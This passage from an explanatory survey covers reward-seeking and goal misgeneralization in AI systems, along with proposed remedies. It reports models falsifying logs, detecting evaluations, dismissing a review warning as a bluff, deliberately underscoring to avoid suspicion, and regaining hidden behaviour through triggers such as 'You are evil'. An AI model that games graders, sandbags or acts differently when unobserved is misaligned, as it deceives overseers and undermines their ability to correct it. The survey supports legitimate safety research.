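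On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise. Incentives mattered more than reasoning length. In another test, the prompt warned the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and its awareness of being evaluated rose over training. There was no such rise when the prompt warned that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

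OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The table compares the last checkpoint before that training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, before | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
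| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row may mean that the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which.

A fair objection is that metagaming is often just a sensible way to interpret a request. Anyone who receives a strange request will wonder who wrote it and why, and a model that never did so would misunderstand many ordinary users. What counts as metagaming also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the scenario, which the model can't see.

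Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept part of this. They write that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. They looked for signs that the model had adopted a villainous persona and found none. Successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments. They are concerned, however, that a model must reason this way before it can deliberately evade oversight. A model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check may also behave differently when it thinks nobody will.

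### A number and a hint

It can be hard to tell whether a model believed an elaborate scenario. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test, in which the model has to output a number. The instructions call for one kind of number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow the hint.

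The late o3 checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than both the early checkpoint and the released model, and this held when the researchers reworded the instructions. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it.

The researchers renamed the field that contained the hint to test whether the model used the hint because it was so conspicuous that it seemed meant to be used. The model followed hints labelled "reward" and, increasingly over training, "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled as something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". If the model had been using every conspicuous hint, the label would have made no difference.

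Confusion doesn't explain the behaviour well either. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned and that they did not want it to. It also did so after a warning that a human would read its reasoning if it violated the user's instructions. In one transcript, it decided the warning was probably a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

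### Reward as the goal or as a means

A model that seeks reward may seek it as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these motives, because both make a model respond to its beliefs about the grader.

A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that the number test does distinguish a model that just wants the reward from one with a secret long-term aim. A model with a secret aim would be foolish to reveal bad behaviour for a trivial reward, so a model that does reveal it probably just wants the reward. The commenter therefore calls the setup an honesty test.

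One of the researchers replies that nobody can tell from this evidence. The model often convinces itself that it won't get caught, or that the developers secretly want it to follow the hint, so it may not think it is revealing anything. At this stage, training had put little pressure on it to look well behaved. It might also judge, perhaps correctly, that nobody would do expensive retraining over a toy test.

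The commenter still thinks that following the hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. That seems right if the model plans each move around its long-term aim, but it is less convincing if the model has acquired a strong habit of chasing reward, because the habit could persist whatever the original motive was.

They also disagree about why the released o3 games its tasks less often. The commenter thinks safety training mostly fixed the behaviour for the right reasons. The researcher answers that the released model still exploits flawed rewards in use, and that it improved partly because it recognizes tests. Both agree that the training reduced the problem, but the researcher doubts that it removed the cause.

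### What is known about released models

The gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 2 points for Kimi K2.5, both of which are released models. This suggests that released models differ a great deal, although the OpenAI-themed documents may again have understated Kimi's responsiveness.

Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has had safety training, by putting the preferences in its prompt. When they were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. When the message began with a one-line label hinting that the task involved a subtle bug, the model instead favoured users by 5 points and OpenAI's leadership by 9. One transcript includes speculation that the conflict was a trap. Because one line changed the results so much, they are weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 behaves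 in ordinary use.

More evidence comes from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. Højmark and colleagues review several from Anthropic:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
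- Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were hard to exploit, and the distinction grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.
- An early version of Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

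The Fable result is the most informative of these because Anthropic intervened on the representation and saw the behaviour change. The Opus figure shows only that the model registered a grader, which might not have affected its behaviour. In a separate pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

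Written metagaming appears rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures exclude anything a model considers but doesn't write down.

The low rates fit most people's experience, since people rely on these models for real work, and a model that searched for a grader in every conversation would be close to useless. Højmark and colleagues can explain this because they treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of task. A model may follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in a chat and reason about graders in a coding task that resembles its training.

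Some of the bad behaviour that users see may also be habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without thinking about reward. Their method could help identify such habits, because a habit should stay the same when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

Investigators found that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 evaluation acted on mistaken beliefs about how they were scored.

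The 87% and 9% figures for o3 come from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released. Højmark and colleagues applied the document method only to checkpoints from before safety training, so there are no corresponding figures for the released model.

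## Trials of methods for recovering the intended goal

The simplest remedy for a hidden goal is to tell the agent what it is. Gemini won far more DiG-bench games when researchers gave it the rules and win conditions. But a network that learned CoinRun from pixels can't read instructions, and designers often can't write down everything they want. Other remedies must get the missing information from other sources, such as different training levels, a supervisor, or the person the agent is supposed to help.

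### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training against an ideal regret-seeking adversary prevents goal misgeneralization. They also used three small grid worlds to test the adversaries that researchers can build today. The first is the maze with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 10% down to one in 100,000, then tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels.

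Ordinary training draws levels at random. The adversarial methods keep a store of levels instead:

1. The adversary draws new levels and estimates the agent's regret in each.
2. It stores the levels with the highest regret and discards the rest.
3. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the adversary updates its estimates.
4. In a more advanced method called ACCEL, the adversary also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

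The adversary's estimate of regret depends on the best possible return in a level. In practice, this is approximated by the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact maximum, which they could do only because the grid worlds are simple.

Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to greatly reduce the failure, so the threshold evidently depends on the environment. In the corner world, every adversarial method worked at 1%, and some worked well below that. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

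With the practical estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the keys world. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, all of which the agent could open. An agent that wastes its time on keys may never have opened more than one chest. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 2. In an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages two, its estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore picks the ordinary level over the one that would expose the agent's mistake.

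In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. This is encouraging, but someone still has to supply an editor that can move the cheese, and a designer who never imagined the cheese anywhere else might not think to include one.

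### Keeping more than one goal open

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried to make a CoinRun agent recognize that its rewards fit two goals. They first trained it in the usual way, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right and receiving no rewards. It saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

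The agent could then maximize the average of the two, or it could show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which was right. In that version, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the candidate the person chose, still without real rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
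| Average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Candidate goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent scored 59.1%, only 3.6 points better than a program that ignores the coin, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to skill at avoiding hazards. An agent given one answer from a person beat the same program by 16.2 points. It also turned back for coins in places where the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall.

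The agent trained with ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Without a comparison to an agent trained directly on moved coins, it is unclear how much of the remaining failure is due to a lack of skill. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard to tell why it found these two candidates. DivDis, a published method, trains one network with several outputs. It trains the outputs to match the labels on the training examples but to differ from each other on new, unlabelled ones. Like ACE, it needs new examples that include situations that distinguish between the candidate goals.

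In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent considers several possible goals even when the designer has written a reward function. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming that the designer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The agent models the probability of the designer writing a particular reward as proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* is the return that the resulting behaviour earns in that environment under the designer's true goal. The number *β* sets how carefully the designer is assumed to choose.

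In one example, the eleven-square corridor has the coin on square 10, with *γ* = 0.9 and *β* = 5. The designer can write a reward for reaching the right-hand end, the left-hand end or the coin, and chooses the right-hand end. The agent initially assigns equal probability to each of the three being the true goal.

| True goal | Return from the written reward | Chance of writing it | Agent's belief afterwards |
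|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0.656 | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Coin | 0.656 | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Left-hand end | 0 | 3.5% | 3.4% |

The agent now almost rules out the left-hand end, but it considers the coin as likely as the goal that the designer wrote down. Suppose the next corridor has the coin on square 2, and the attempt continues after the agent picks it up. Running straight to the right-hand end has an expected return of 0.32, while fetching the coin first has an expected return of 0.56, so the agent fetches the coin first. Also visiting the left-hand end on the way would lower the expected return to 0.52, because that end has only a 3.4% chance of being the goal.

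The 2017 experiments used a more cautious planner that judged each plan by its worst outcome among the plausible rewards. With this planner, a simulated robot avoided lava because its designer had not considered lava when writing the reward. Such a robot may also avoid harmless things the designer had not considered. The method also can't recover a goal missing from its list of candidates.

### Knowing when to ask

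In 2024, Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was unusually uncertain about its next action, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The agent then handed that decision to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places.

With each of the five uncertainty measures tested, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it mostly asked for help after reaching the far wall, and rarely when it encountered the misplaced coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the expert then stepped in earlier. A detector for unusual observations, applied to the agent's internal features, did about as well as random asking, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin either.

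To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both collected more coins than the expert alone.

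These controllers are not a practical remedy, because a developer who could train them on the test levels could train the agent there instead. They do show that good timing helped a lot. But an agent that has no internal representation of the coin can't notice that the coin is in the wrong place.

### Letting a language model judge the behaviour

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model as the supervisor. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze and paused training two thirds of the way through. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, descriptions of 300 of the mouse's runs and asked how the training might fail in other mazes. 80% of its answers included the problem that seeking the cheese and seeking its location were indistinguishable.

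The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs and picked the better one in each. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so the researchers asked it about every pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices, then used it in place of the original reward to finish training the mouse in the original mazes.

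The result depended on how much the cheese had moved in those original mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear. The feedback improved performance at seven of these sizes, most at size 4. With larger regions, the ordinary agent increasingly learned to find the cheese without the feedback. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the feedback made no difference. A better judge would probably not have changed that, because the mouse finished its training in mazes where both goals earned the same reward.

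GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be useful without being able to do the task, although one that is wrong 23% of the time adds a lot of noise.

### Making a person's goal the unknown

An assistance game builds the agent's uncertainty about the goal into the problem. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ is the assistant's. Only the person knows *θ*, which describes the goal. The assistant chooses its actions based on what both have done so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this setup in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Fern and colleagues had described a version of it in 2014.

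The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to find out what the person wants. Suppose a wall needs eleven blocks, either all wood or all stone, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point. If the assistant places a block immediately, its expected reward for that block is 0. If it waits for the person to place the first block, it can place the other ten correctly and earn 10 points. The person also has a reason to start with an informative block, unlike a demonstrator in ordinary IRL.

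For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one, modelled on the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without being shown the design. Each cell in the 11 by 10 by 10 space can be empty or hold one of nine types of block, which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

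A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and the rewards most clearly discouraged placing more. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts what belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158.

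Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited people to build the same house alone and with three different assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human 4.0, and a network trained to imitate an expert assistant 1.7. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and after a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

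The main objection is that the assistant's guesses are only as accurate as its model of the person. If the model doesn't allow for human mistakes, the assistant may think a misplaced block is part of the plan and copy it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. The table shows how much of a house three of these models finished when working alone.

| Model of the person | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
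|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize reward | 79% | 99% |
| Trained to imitate people | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% |

The researchers chose the combined model, which they had based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. It was accurate enough for the assistant to help real participants, which is better evidence than any simulation. But building a house from a fixed plan is a favourable case, because the participants knew exactly what they wanted. Someone asking for help with an essay may change their mind halfway through.

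The method also needs realistic goals to train on and a way to score how well the assistant achieves them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models with simulated users, each given a written task, and having another language model judge the result. The assistant would then gain less by fooling the user, though it could still gain by fooling the judge.

### Why more situations may not help against a model that predicts its grader

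Højmark and colleagues point out that new training examples can't penalize a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward. Correcting the grader's mistakes only gives that model the same score as one that does the intended task.

Regret-seeking adversaries have the same problem, because a model that always earns the maximum reward has zero regret on every level, which leaves the adversary no regret to maximize. The method also needs correctly rewarded levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. No such levels exist when the proxy is "satisfy the grader", because the two goals conflict only where the grader is wrong.

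The argument depends on the model predicting the grader correctly. If it predicts a careless check and gets a thorough one, it loses marks, so surprise inspections could discourage playing to the grader, though they would also train the model to predict inspections. Predicting a grader may be harder than doing the task, which could favour the intended goal. But the o3 checkpoints became more responsive to the grader as training went on, so a developer can't rely on that.

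### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A developer who knows that the training data reward a bad behaviour but can't fix the data can also change the instructions. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leaves that request out when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn to behave badly only when told to.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. They added one of four instructions to the training prompts, such as that the code should work only on the provided test case. With each of the four, the trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than after training without an added instruction. With two of them, it also did better than before training, although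 every training example was a cheat, presumably because it learned useful things from the examples, such as how to format code.

How well the method works can depend on small differences in wording. In a test with arithmetic problems, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with users. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

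Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from changing the prompt, whatever the new instruction is. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a model can tie everything it learns to the training prompt, including the desired behaviour. When they rephrased the prompts, both the desired and the unwanted behaviour carried over more to ordinary use. This can't explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

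Wichers and colleagues trained only on fixed examples, but later work applied the method to reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time during training with the added instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed it. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Africa and Holmes also report that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

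*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels training prompts with a description of how the answer will be evaluated. The model is meant to learn how good behaviour depends on the evaluation, so that it behaves better under a stricter one. This might make a model's attention to its grader useful, but so far the evidence comes from two small proof-of-concept experiments.

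### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation requires the developer to know about the bad behaviour in advance, so it can't remove a proxy that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't stop the model from learning the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious. The model behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behaviour.

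Accidental triggers are more worrying, because a developer may not think to test for them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that innocent prompts can set off the behaviour if they resemble the inoculation prompt in form, even if they mean the opposite. A model can therefore pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a user's prompt happens to have a similar form. Training a model on its own outputs or including written reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their models, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

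One improvement is to show the model some good behaviour without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a clean 5% of the training examples, repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. They inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and, on average, preserved more of the desired behaviour. Inoculating a clean example by mistake does little harm, but a bad example among the clean ones teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts.

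Users could still bring back the behaviour by asking for it. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a token, an artificial word they taught to the model and removed before use so that nobody could type it. They tested this on models trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English instruction, a Qwen model inoculated with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time. With the removed token, the figure was 0.1%.

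Africa and Holmes conclude that the behaviour is hidden rather than deleted. With access to a Gemma model's weights, they found strings of text that brought back nearly as much of it as the English instruction method allowed. The token also failed on some behaviours. For example, Qwen trained with the token agreed with users' wrong arithmetic answers in 27% of cases, compared with 30% after training without inoculation.

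Even when inoculation reduces agreement with a user's wrong answers, the model may not do what the designer wanted. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that placing the inoculation instruction after the user's message reduced this agreement by 21 percentage points on average. But the model rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in less than 0.6% of cases under every condition. More often it refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.
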